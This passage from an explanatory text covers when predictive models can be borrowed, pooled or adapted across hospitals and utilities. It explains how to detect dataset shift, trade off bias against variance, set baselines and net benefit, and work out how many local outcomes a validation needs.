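Sensor placement can also make data misleading without any obvious sign. Water pressure rises by about 1 bar for every 10 metres of descent, so a sensor at the foot of a 30-metre hill reads about 3 bar more than one at the top of the same pipe. The type of instrument can also affect what the data mean. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a blood pressure model that had a negative R² when it was transferred between two intensive-care databases. One suggested reason is that automatic monitors take readings whatever the patient's condition, whereas staff take manual readings when something prompts them to.

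### Training a model to spot the difference

These checks work only if someone thinks to make them, but the classifier test can reveal mismatches that nobody suspected. An analyst mixes equal numbers of source and local records, removes the outcomes, and trains a second model to tell which operator each record came from. The analyst then tests this classifier on records left out of its training. If the two sets are alike, it will be right about half the time. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), very high accuracy means that the two sets hardly overlap and the original model will probably not transfer well.

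The test is most useful for showing which inputs distinguish the sites. At the small utility, diameter would separate the two sets almost perfectly. Once the units are corrected, the analyst reruns the test and checks the next input. The method also works on raw recordings. *Learning domain-invariant classifiers for infant cry sounds* (2023) reports that a simple network could identify the hospital where a baby's cry was recorded.

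High accuracy is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, because the site may be recognisable from an input that barely affects the prediction. Relationship shift is still possible when accuracy is low, since inputs alone can't reveal it.

Small operators also have more trouble ruling out chance. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which tests whether the classifier's accuracy is significantly above 50%. To pass at the 5% level, the classifier must get at least 59 of 100 unseen records right, or at least 15 of 20, so a test on 20 records will detect only a large difference.

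Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, measured how often the test detected simulated changes in photographs of the retina. It detected a change in image quality 14% of the time with 10 test images, 47% with 50 and 81% with 100. These rates overstate what the test can do with so few images, because its classifier had already trained on 1,000 images from each side. The test needed 30,000 training images to reliably detect a change in the balance of men and women, which people can't see in such photographs. But 150 images from each side were enough to detect pictures of worse quality than any in the source data.

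Comparing one input at a time needs fewer records because there is no classifier to train. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which *MLHOps* (2023) lists for this purpose, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F_source(x) − F_local(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of records with a value of x or less. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, such as diameters in millimetres and in inches. With 20 inputs, an analyst should require a P value below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, for each, to avoid false alarms. The test misses odd combinations, such as plastic pipes with installation dates in 1900, if materials and dates each look normal separately.

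### When the vendor keeps its data

Both tests need the source operator's records, which a vendor may refuse to share. Summary statistics can replace some of these records. For each input, the local operator can ask for the unit, the median and quartiles, the share of missing values, and the code for "none". If the city's median diameter is 203 and the utility's is 8, the utility probably records diameters in inches and the city in millimetres, because the ratio is about 25.4, the number of millimetres in an inch.

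The summary table for ARMD-Predict shows that such figures can reveal some differences between sites and hide others. One input is an index of neighbourhood deprivation from 1 to 100. Its median was 3 at Stanford and 80 at ECU Health, a real difference between the patients. The index was missing for 4.5% of patients at UT Southwestern and 44.6% at Mass General Brigham. Mass General Brigham's median of 18 looks unremarkable, and readers can learn only from a note that its figure is an average over a postal area, while the others are national percentiles.

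Summary statistics can also show how much the two operators' cases overlap. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes weighting one set of records until its averages match the other's. Suppose 10% of the small utility's 1,000 pipes are cast iron, compared with 70% in the city. To match the city, each cast-iron pipe needs a weight of 7 and every other pipe a weight of 1/3. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is then 200, so the utility has the equivalent of 200 pipes for any comparison with the city's results.

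A vendor that won't share even summaries can still supply a dozen invented cases with the scores the model should give them. The utility enters these cases in the same form as its own records, with diameters in inches. If its system returns 11.5% for a 6-inch main and the vendor's sheet lists 5.1%, the utility has found the unit error before replacing any pipes.

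## Choosing between a borrowed, pooled, adapted or simple local model

After converting its diameters to millimetres, the utility still has to decide which model to run. It can use the vendor's model unchanged or choose from alternatives that need different amounts of local data.

A pooled model is trained on the combined records of several operators, like the models from the Norwegian utilities. If the target operator's records aren't among them, the pooled model is still a borrowed one, though it was trained on more varied data than a model from a single source. Federated training is meant to achieve the same result without operators sharing their records. Each operator, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) to a central server, which averages them and sends the average back for another round of training.

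Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on local cases. A hierarchical model makes a separate estimate for each operator but pulls it towards the group's average, most strongly for operators with few records. An operator can also do without outside data by following a simple rule, such as replacing the pipes that have broken most often, or by fitting a small regression to its own records.

| Option | Local outcomes needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
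|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed model, unchanged | None to run it, some to test it | Licence, input checks | Local habits differ and nobody notices |
| Pooled model | None, but local records help | Sharing agreements, a common data format | The largest contributors dominate |
| Federated model | As for a pooled model | Software at every site, repeated exchanges | As for a pooled model, or the averaging works badly |
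| Fine-tuned model | Hundreds of cases, or months of readings | Access to the weights, an analyst | The model fits chance patterns in a small sample |
| Hierarchical model | A handful of events | A statistician, figures from similar operators | Too much trust in a dissimilar source |
| Simple local rule or regression | A few years of events, or some hundreds of cases | Little | It misses what a few inputs can't show |

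### Bias and variance

These options trade one kind of error against another. For an estimate of a true local value, such as a utility's break rate,

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging estimates from many fresh datasets. Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one dataset to the next. A borrowed estimate isn't affected by chance in the local records, but it is off by however much the source differs from the target. A purely local estimate is right on average but may be far off when records are few.

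Suppose similar utilities average 0.10 breaks per kilometre of main per year. A small utility has recorded breaks on 20 km of mains for three years, or 60 km-years. If breaks are independent, the variance of its observed rate is the true rate divided by 60. At a true rate of 0.15, the borrowed average of 0.10 is off by 0.05, and the local rate has a typical error of √(0.15 / 60), which is also 0.05. The borrowed average has the smaller typical error only if the true rate is between 0.067 and 0.15. With ten times as much local data, that range shrinks to between 0.088 and 0.114.

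Each additional parameter an operator estimates from its own records adds variance. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) calculates how many patients a hospital would need to train its own model and compares that number with the patient counts at 33 hospitals in a lung-screening trial. Estimating four slopes locally and holding the other eight fixed required 1,110 patients, which 12 of the hospitals had. Estimating all twelve slopes required 6,043, which none had.

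### Partial pooling

The small utility doesn't have to choose between the two rates. Suppose it recorded 12 breaks in its 60 km-years, a rate of 0.20. It can treat the other utilities' experience as extra local data, with a weight of, say, 50 km-years. At their rate of 0.10, that is 5 breaks, so the combined estimate is

(5 + 12) / (50 + 60) = 17 / 110 ≈ 0.155.

For 20 km of mains, the combined estimate is about three breaks a year, compared with two using only the other utilities' rate and four using only the utility's own. The combined estimate depends on the amount of local data and the weight given to the other utilities' data.

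| Local record | Weight of the other utilities | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 breaks in 60 km-years | 50 km-years (5 breaks) | 17 / 110 = 0.155 |
| 120 breaks in 600 km-years | 50 km-years (5 breaks) | 125 / 650 = 0.192 |
| 12 breaks in 60 km-years | 10 km-years (1 break) | 13 / 70 = 0.186 |
| 12 breaks in 60 km-years | 500 km-years (50 breaks) | 62 / 560 = 0.111 |

The weight should depend on how similar the utilities are. In the standard version of this calculation, breaks follow a Poisson distribution and the utilities' true rates follow a gamma distribution. The right weight is the average rate divided by the variance of the true rates. A weight of 50 km-years is right if true rates vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the utilities differ more, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the others are a poorer guide and the weight falls to 10. A weight of 500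 requires a standard deviation of only 0.014.

A hierarchical model estimates this spread from all the utilities' records, so nobody has to guess the weight. The estimate will be rough with only four or five utilities. With a weight of 50, the model also gives a 90% chance that the small utility's true rate lies between 0.10 and 0.22.

The local record can also show that a weight is too high. If the true rate were 0.10, the utility would have only about a 2% chance of seeing 12 or more breaks in 60 km-years. It should therefore doubt any weight that pulls the estimate almost to 0.10.

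### Damaged houses and bridges

Fine-tuning can work in much the same way. Saeednejad and Padgett (2026), in *Bridging Data Gaps in Structural Fragility Modeling through Transfer Learning*, adapted models that predict whether a storm or earthquake will destroy a structure. For houses, they chose the coefficients θ that minimise

loss on local cases + (μ / 2) × ‖θ − θ_source‖²,

where θ_source holds the borrowed model's coefficients. A very large μ leaves the borrowed model as it was, and a μ of zero gives a purely local one, so μ does the job of the weight in km-years.

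They tested this on 324 houses in Fort Myers, Florida, after Hurricane Ian in 2022. The study's percentages imply the following counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Destroyed houses found, of 102 | Houses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed, unchanged | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on local data only | 48% | 96 | 258 |
| Fine-tuned | 80% | 67 | 97 |
| Fine-tuned, with two extra local inputs | 92% | 93 | 111 |

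The borrowed model predicted that every house would survive, and it was 69% accurate because 69% of them did. The local model made the opposite mistake and predicted that most would not survive. The fine-tuned model was much better than either. Some of the gain in the last row comes from the two new inputs, the building's age and its distance from the shore. Saeednejad and Padgett chose these inputs by how well they worked on the same houses, so the 92% is probably somewhat too high.

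One study classified damage to pre-1970 concrete bridges from the 2001 Nisqually earthquake in Washington State by combining three published models and correcting the result with local damage records. The published models classified between 39% and 61% of bridges correctly, a local model 74%, and the combined model 81%. These percentages would fit a total of 31 bridges. If that was the total, the combined model classified only two more bridges correctly than the local one.

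### Negative transfer

Source data can also make local predictions worse, which is called negative transfer. This happens when the source data adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance.

Adding data with similar inputs can make a model worse, as it did in Saeednejad and Padgett's third test. They had records of 27 bridge spans from Hurricane Katrina, five of which had failed, and 237 simulated spans from the Houston area. A model trained on only the 27 real spans had an AUROC of 0.66. Adding the 139 simulated spans that most resembled the real ones lowered it to 0.52, hardly better than chance. When they kept only the 52 simulated spans whose outcomes also agreed with a local model's predictions, the AUROC rose to 0.73. Similar inputs were not enough, which points to relationship shift.

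The improvement to 0.73 is less certain than the poor result that preceded it. With five failures, the confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.91. The description also suggests that the researchers built the filter using all 27 spans, in which case the test cases influenced the choice of training data.

Training on many sources makes a bad match less likely. *GenTL* (2025) fine-tuned models of how one building heats and cools for use in another. In 64 pairs of buildings, the fine-tuned model did worse than a naive forecast. When a model was trained on many buildings before fine-tuning, its error was never more than 58% of the naive forecast's. *GenTL* calls the 64 failures negative transfer. Under the stricter definition, transfer is negative only if the model does worse than one trained from scratch on the target building, and these models did better. The source data helped them, but not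 enough to make them useful.

### Where local training overtakes borrowing

The most useful experiment for a small hospital is in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). They predicted deaths in intensive care at a university hospital in Dresden, using between 250 and 16,000 of its own patients. They trained each model twice, once on the Dresden patients alone and once with 55,832 patients from Boston added. Logistic regression did better without the Boston patients once it had about 500 from Dresden. An additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input, needed about 1,250, and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, needed about 4,250.

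If those numbers held for a rural hospital with 250 admissions a year, it would need two years of records for the regression, five for the additive model and 17 for XGBoost. These figures are only a rough guide, because the number of deaths or readmissions matters more than the number of patients. The method of pooling also matters. At the crossover for logistic regression, there were more than 100 Boston patients for every local one, and each patient counted equally. This is like giving the other utilities a weight of thousands of km-years. A hierarchical model would have given Boston less weight, so the outside data might have stayed useful for longer.

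Simple models also transferred better. When Bohlen and colleagues used a model from one hospital unchanged at the other, only logistic regression and the additive model ever performed best. A hospital with almost no outcome data of its own should therefore probably prefer a simple borrowed model to a complex one that scored slightly higher at the hospital where it was trained.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, doubts, like Youssef and colleagues, that readmission models should work everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he exempts models based purely on biology, but argues that for other models, hospitals should share training recipes rather than the models themselves. The Dresden results partly support this. When models were moved from Boston to Dresden, AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.20 for length of stay, which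 depends on discharge habits, and by 0.06 to 0.10 for death. It fell by only 0.04 to 0.09 for readmission, but those models started with an AUROC of at most about 0.65, so they had less to lose. A hospital using a shared recipe also needs patients to train the model on, and 37 readmissions a year will support only a few inputs.

The amount of local data at which a local model catches up with a borrowed or pooled one differs between studies. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays at three US health systems to study models that predict the next event in a patient's record. With little local data, a federated model from the other two systems generally beat a local one. Local models became competitive at around 3,000 training examples, though the point varied by hospital and measure.

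Pooling all three systems' records then raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816 for the best event model and from 0.793 to 0.795 for boosted trees. Federated training came within 0.024 of pooling for the same kind of model, and most of the benefit came in the first five to ten rounds of exchange. The averaging method mattered much more, since FedAdam lost between 0.13 and 0.17. Smaller sites may gain more from federation. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that a federated heart-disease model matched or beat local ones at four of five sites, with F1 gains of about 3% at two sites with few patients.

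Burkhart and colleagues also report that moving an event model to another system lowered AUROC by only 0.025, compared with 0.079 for boosted trees. This comparison may favour the event models, because the paper's description suggests that their last step, a logistic regression, was trained on each hospital's own patients. That would make them adapted models rather than borrowed ones. Even with local training of that kind, a model pretrained on Stanford's records in *FoMoH* (2025) did worse at Columbia's medical centre than both the same model pretrained there and a model built for the task. Columbia recorded an average of 118 distinct events a year, compared with 29 at Stanford. The models in Burkhart's study may have transferred better because experts had converted the three systems' records to a common format.

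Some borrowed models fail so badly that almost any adaptation is worthwhile. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes a model that predicts intensive-care deaths. Its AUROC was 0.83 and 0.87 on two outside databases but 0.49 on a third, from Amsterdam. After local adaptation, the AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.986.

For meters and sensors, the amounts are weeks or months:

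- In *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026), one month of readings from the target building was no better than two weeks, but three months cut the error by more than half. Updating only the last 455 numbers in the model beat updating all of them, probably because full retraining on so little data overwrote useful patterns from the source.
- *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting* (2026) moved a solar forecast from Australia to simulated sites in Bangladesh. Transfer cut the error by 24% with one month of local data and by 14% with three.
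- *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* used body sensors on patients whose walking freezes. Fine-tuning stopped improving after about 50 minutes of labelled recordings, while training from scratch took 90 to 270 minutes to level off, at a lower score.

There is no general threshold for how much local data is needed. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, which adapted a model to nursing-home residents, found that each addition of local data helped less than the one before. It explicitly does not set a minimum.

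### Tabular foundation models

General-purpose models do not remove this choice, because someone still has to supply past cases. A tabular foundation model, for example, is a large neural network pretrained on millions of simulated tables. The user gives it a table of past cases with their outcomes, and it returns a probability for each new case without further training. If the past cases are local, this is a kind of local model, and if they come from a big hospital, it is a borrowed one.

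Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three current foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a logistic regression designed for small samples. The patients were simulated, so Ebrahim knew each one's true risk. In 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios, the foundation models' calibration slopes were as good as the regression's, within a margin set in advance. The slopes were clearly better only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate (about six events). The foundation models did better across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, where their calibration error was clearly lower than the regression's in 25% to 38%, mostly those with few patients and many inputs, and clearly higher in none.

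A small operator may well gain something from these models, but it still needs data. Even when Ebrahim used 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, only 63% to 83% of the training samples gave well-calibrated probabilities with the regression, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2. TabICLv2 did much worse, largely because of a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme.

Ebrahim also tested the models with past cases from elsewhere. In one real dataset, 80% of patients in the source population died or became dependent after a stroke, compared with 55% in the target population, and every model greatly overstated the risk. In a sepsis dataset, the outcome rate was 4.9% in the source population and 19% in the target population, and every model greatly understated the risk. The foundation models needed the same local correction of their probabilities as the regression.

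Tabular foundation models don't reliably rank patients better either. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) tested an older version, TabPFN 2.5, on 12 medical tasks. It beat the best conventional model on two and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC, and typically took over five times as long. But the smallest dataset had 788 patients, so the study is weak evidence about operators with fewer.

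### Language models

A clinician can use a language model without a table of data, by describing a patient in a prompt and asking for a probability. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted trees trained on local records. The models had to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and which emergency patients at a Boston hospital would need intensive care within 24 hours.

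| Model | Vanderbilt AUROC | Vanderbilt Brier score | Boston AUROC | Boston Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five example patients | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25, about the same as GPT-4 scored at Vanderbilt.

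The local tree models performed much better, but their two datasets contained 28,880 and 393,576 records, more than any small hospital has. Many of the Vanderbilt inputs also came from logs of staff activity in the records system, which a general-purpose model has little chance of interpreting correctly for a particular hospital.

Newer language models do much better. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them, including GPT-5 and several DeepSeek models. One task was to predict deaths from structured hospital records. GPT-4o, with examples in its prompt, scored highest among the language models, with an AUROC of 0.86. The best conventional model reached 0.80 when trained on ten patients and 0.94 on the full dataset. On a simpler dataset, a conventional model trained on ten patients scored 0.99.

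Most small operators have more than ten cases but far fewer than a full research database, and the comparison does not include datasets in that range. It is therefore unclear whether a regression trained on 500 local patients would beat the language models.

The case for language models is stronger when the data are written notes. Given discharge summaries, the best language model predicted 30-day readmission with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the best conventional model trained on structured records. This could help a rural hospital, which has summaries for all its patients. But when five clinicians graded the language model's reasoning on this task, they gave it only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety.

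Newer models are now available and may do better still, but they can't infer from a patient's record that the town has a district nurse. A hospital could mention the nurse in the prompt, which it can't do with an ordinary readmission score. Neither study tested whether such information helps.

### The baseline every candidate must beat

A candidate is worth adopting only if it beats, on the operator's own cases, the best prediction the operator could make without it. That baseline depends on what the prediction is for:

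- For probabilities, it is the local average, given to every case. If 15% of a hospital's patients are readmitted, telling everyone "15%" gives a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. A model with a higher score has worse probabilities than a single number on a sticky note.
- For rankings, it is the best rule that uses one column of the records, such as past breaks for pipes or earlier admissions for patients.
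- For forecasts, it is persistence, which repeats the last comparable reading, such as the same hour last week.

Rankings and probabilities need separate baselines. In Boston, GPT-3.5 had a better Brier score than GPT-4 (0.060 against 0.219, where lower is better), but it ranked patients hardly better than chance. When few patients have the outcome, a model can get a low Brier score by giving everyone a low probability.

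These baselines are harder to beat than they look. With one month of data, the solar model trained from scratch did slightly worse than persistence. In *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, persistence beat neural networks that had up to six months of local data, even those pretrained on synthetic profiles. With nine months of data, the networks did better than persistence.

Greater forecast accuracy may also be worth very little. The same researchers simulated ten households that shared a battery and charged it when power was cheap. The best neural network cut the households' energy costs by 7.18%. A much simpler method, which averages similar past days, was less accurate but cut them by 7.21%.

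## Testing the model on a small number of local outcomes

The rural hospital can compare a readmission score with a simple rule only on patients whose outcomes it knows, and it has about 37 readmissions a year. Local validation means testing a model on the target operator's own cases and outcomes. With so few outcomes, luck can make a useless model look good, especially if the operator tries several measures and cut-offs and reports the most flattering. It therefore helps to work in a fixed order:

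1. Write down the decision the model will inform, and the results that would lead to accepting or rejecting it.
2. Run the model on past records.
3. Run it on new cases without acting on its output.
4. Check a random sample of cases whose outcomes nobody would otherwise record.
5. Decide, or keep collecting.

### Local and external validation

External validation tests a model on data that wasn't used to develop it, often from another institution. Youssef and colleagues object that researchers usually choose these datasets because they are available, and that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are. They would replace external validation with recurring local validation, which means testing the model at every site before launch and regularly afterwards. They think a site without past data should run a pilot, even if the model has succeeded at a hospital with similar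 patients. In the published version of this argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues add that teams act differently on the same recommendation, so a test elsewhere can't show whether a model is useful locally.

The argument for large external studies is that small ones give imprecise results. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. A small hospital that tests a model once on so few patients can't tell how far chance has shifted its result.

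The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Riley, Snell and colleagues also want the test data to represent the population that will use the model, so a large local study would satisfy both. A small operator can't run one, so it needs both the precise evidence from other sites and the vague evidence from its own. The external studies show whether the model works anywhere and how much its performance varies between sites, while the local test can catch a gross failure.

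Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, require at least one external test before a model goes on sale, then a test on past records at each new site, fine-tuning where feasible, and regular repeats. They concede that this is practical only where outcomes are easy to obtain, and that rare outcomes may leave too few cases for both fine-tuning and testing. Three of the four authors are affiliated with x-cardiac, a medical device company, and the scheme gives manufacturers a lasting role because hospitals can't retrain the devices themselves.

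Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning on the first local cases. This is a serious drawback for a hospital with 15 or 37 outcomes a year, because cases used to adjust a model can't also be used to test it fairly.

### Fixing the decision first

A predicted risk matters when it triggers an action, such as a phone call for every patient at 20% or more. The threshold implies a trade-off. Someone who acts at 20% accepts up to four wasted calls for each call to a patient who would have been readmitted. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put hits and false alarms on one scale:

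NB = TP / n − (FP / n) × z / (1 − z),

where z is the threshold, TP the number of flagged cases that had the outcome (true positives), FP the number that did not (false positives), and n the number of all cases. At a threshold of 20%, z / (1 − z) is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel one hit. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0. Acting on everybody has a net benefit of φ − (1 − φ) × z / (1 − z), where φ is the share of cases with the outcome. A model is worth using at that threshold only if it beats both.

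The borrowed model ranked the small utility's 1,000 pipes perfectly, but using the city's 20% threshold, the utility dug up 190 pipes to catch the 30 that would have broken. The net benefit is 0.03 − 0.16 × 0.25, or −0.01, so the utility would do better to leave every pipe in the ground. If it first lowered all the predicted odds so that the predicted number of breaks matched the observed total, the same threshold would select only those 30 pipes, and the net benefit would be 0.03, the highest possible.

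Suppose that two years of the rural hospital's records contain 500 discharges and 75 readmissions, and that the nurse's time justifies a threshold of 20%.

| Who gets a call | Calls | Readmitted patients called | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 500 | 75 | −0.063 |
| Anyone admitted in the previous six months | 110 | 36 | 0.035 |
| Anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more | 150 | 45 | 0.038 |

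The score ranks first, but its lead over a rule based on one column of the records amounts to reaching about one extra readmitted patient in two years, which may not justify the licence fee. The ranking also depends on the threshold. If the nurse has time to spare and would accept nine wasted calls for each useful one, the threshold is 10%. Calling everybody then has a net benefit of 0.056, which the model would have to beat.

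Net benefit counts a call to a patient who would have been readmitted as a success, whether or not the call could have helped. It also suits decisions with a threshold better than those with a fixed budget. A utility that can replace exactly 30 pipes should count how many of the model's top 30 broke, and compare that with the count for the 30 pipes with the most past breaks.

The written rule should specify the threshold, the definition of the outcome, the baseline to beat and the range of O/E ratios the operator could accept. It should also cover what to do if the results are unclear, as they often will be at a small site.

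### How many outcomes the O/E ratio needs

The O/E ratio is the easiest calibration measure to estimate, and its margin of error follows from a short calculation. Let n be the number of cases and O the number with the outcome. If cases are independent, O has a mean of nφ and a variance of nφ(1 − φ). The expected number E is just the sum of the model's predictions, so treat it as fixed. For small fluctuations, the variance of a logarithm is about the variance of the quantity divided by its squared mean:

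Var(ln(O/E)) ≈ nφ(1 − φ) / (nφ)² = (1 − φ) / (nφ).

The standard error is the square root:

SE(ln(O/E)) ≈ √((1 − φ) / (nφ)).

A 95% confidence interval multiplies and divides the observed ratio by e^(1.96 × SE). Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, turn the formula round to find the number of cases for a chosen standard error:

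n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²).

If 5% of cases have the outcome, an operator that wants a standard error of 0.1 needs 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.01), or 1,900 cases. If the observed ratio is 1, the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.22. A site with 300 cases a year has about 15 outcomes, and after one year its interval runs from 0.61 to 1.64.

For uncommon outcomes, 1 − φ is close to 1 and the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of outcomes, so thousands of cases without the outcome add almost no precision. The rural hospital's estimate is a little more precise than that of the site with 15 outcomes because readmission is common. Its 37 readmissions in a year give an interval from about 0.74 to 1.34. That is still too wide to reveal the error from patients readmitted elsewhere, which could make a true ratio of 1.3 appear to be 1.

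These intervals are too wide to justify accepting a model whenever its interval includes 1. That test becomes easier to pass the less data an operator has. For example, a model that predicted 24 outcomes where 15 occurred would pass, because its O/E ratio is 0.63 with an interval from 0.38 to 1.02.

A safer rule requires the whole interval to lie within limits the operator could tolerate, say 0.67 to 1.5. With an outcome rate of 5%, this takes at least 22 outcomes even if the observed ratio is exactly 1. An 80% chance of passing when the true ratio is 1 requires about 60 outcomes, or 1,200 cases. The site with 300 cases a year would need four years to collect that many.

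### Why the calibration slope needs more

The O/E ratio compares the total number of observed outcomes with the total expected, so every outcome counts equally. The slope measures whether observed risk rises as steeply as predicted risk, so it depends on the contrast between low-risk and high-risk cases, and the low-risk cases have hardly any outcomes to compare.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for the slope's standard error. For a well-calibrated model, it can take the form

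SE(b) ≈ 1 / √(n × m × V),

where m is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and V is the variance of logit(pᵢ), with each case weighted by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For uncommon outcomes, n × m is slightly less than the number of outcomes. The formula therefore resembles the one for the O/E ratio, but with the spread of the predictions as an extra factor. If the model gives everyone nearly the same risk, V is close to zero and no realistic amount of data will pin down the slope.

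If the outcome rate is 5% and the model gives about two thirds of patients a risk between 2% and 8% (a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 on the log-odds scale), the operator needs nearly 6,000 cases to estimate the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide. That is about three times as many as for the O/E ratio above. With 300 cases, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7.

Riley, Snell and colleagues worked through a real example, a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Outcomes there were common, at 43%. (The standardised net benefit in the table is net benefit divided by the outcome rate, so its maximum is 1.)

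| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Outcomes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, threshold 10% | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, threshold 30% | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

Riley, Debray and colleagues calculated that testing a model for a rarer outcome, mechanical heart valve failure (1.8% of patients), would need 9,835 patients, including 177 with the outcome. The calibration slope was again the measure that needed the largest sample.

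Many studies use an older rule of thumb instead. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 outcomes and ideally 200. *External validation of clinical prediction models* later tested this by simulation with a model for blood clots in the leg. With 100 outcomes, the interval for the AUROC was 0.09 wide, which is narrow enough for most purposes, but the interval for the slope was 0.46 wide. With 200 outcomes, the slope interval was still 0.33 wide.

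The site with 15 outcomes a year would take almost seven years to reach 100, by which time its care and its patients might have changed. After one year, an observed AUROC of 0.75 would have a confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.88. If the model flagged 12 of the 15 cases with the outcome, the interval for its sensitivity, the share of such cases it flags, would run from 60% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 10 percentage points, which requires about 246 outcomes at a sensitivity of 80%.

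So a small operator can check within a year or two whether a model's total is badly wrong and whether its ranking is much better than chance. It can't check the slope, and should not rely much on the slope its software prints.

### Past records, then a silent trial

Testing starts with past records because they already exist. Three years of records at the site with 300 cases a year give 900 cases and 45 outcomes, with an O/E interval from about 0.75 to 1.33. The model must receive each case as it stood on the day of the prediction, without later corrections or test results, or the evaluation will overstate its performance. If the model fails badly on these records, the operator can stop testing.

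In a silent trial, the model scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. This tests the whole process from the instrument or the keyboard to the score, which past records can't do. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how much can go wrong in that process. The paper's model, built at a children's hospital in Toronto, uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, the AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial on new patients at the same hospital, from August to December 2020, it was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

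The researchers first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images had been through JPEG compression, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before giving them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.84.

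Kwong and colleagues had found this repair by experimenting on the first trial's patients, so they could no longer test it fairly on those patients. They therefore retrained the model with the first trial's data and ran a second silent trial, where the AUROC was 0.92. The hospital was testing its own model and had its own engineers on hand. The same problem can occur with a borrowed model at a site where nobody knows what format the developers used.

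Within weeks of starting a silent trial, long before the outcomes arrive, the operator can also see how many cases the model flags per day, how often an input is missing and whether the score arrives in time to be useful. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists the expected number of alerts among the core results of a silent trial, along with ranking, calibration, net benefit and differences between groups of patients.

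The outcomes take longer to collect. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. The site with 300 cases a year would need three and a half years to reach that number. But it can reach the 60 outcomes that the acceptance rule above requires by adding a silent year to its three years of past records, if the two give similar results and nothing important has changed.

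If the real outcome takes years, an earlier one can sometimes stand in for it. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure an outcome that comes sooner and correlates with the one of interest. The utility could listen for leaks this year instead of waiting five years for breaks. But this would test how well the model predicts leaks, and the correlation between leaks and breaks may vary with the kind of pipe.

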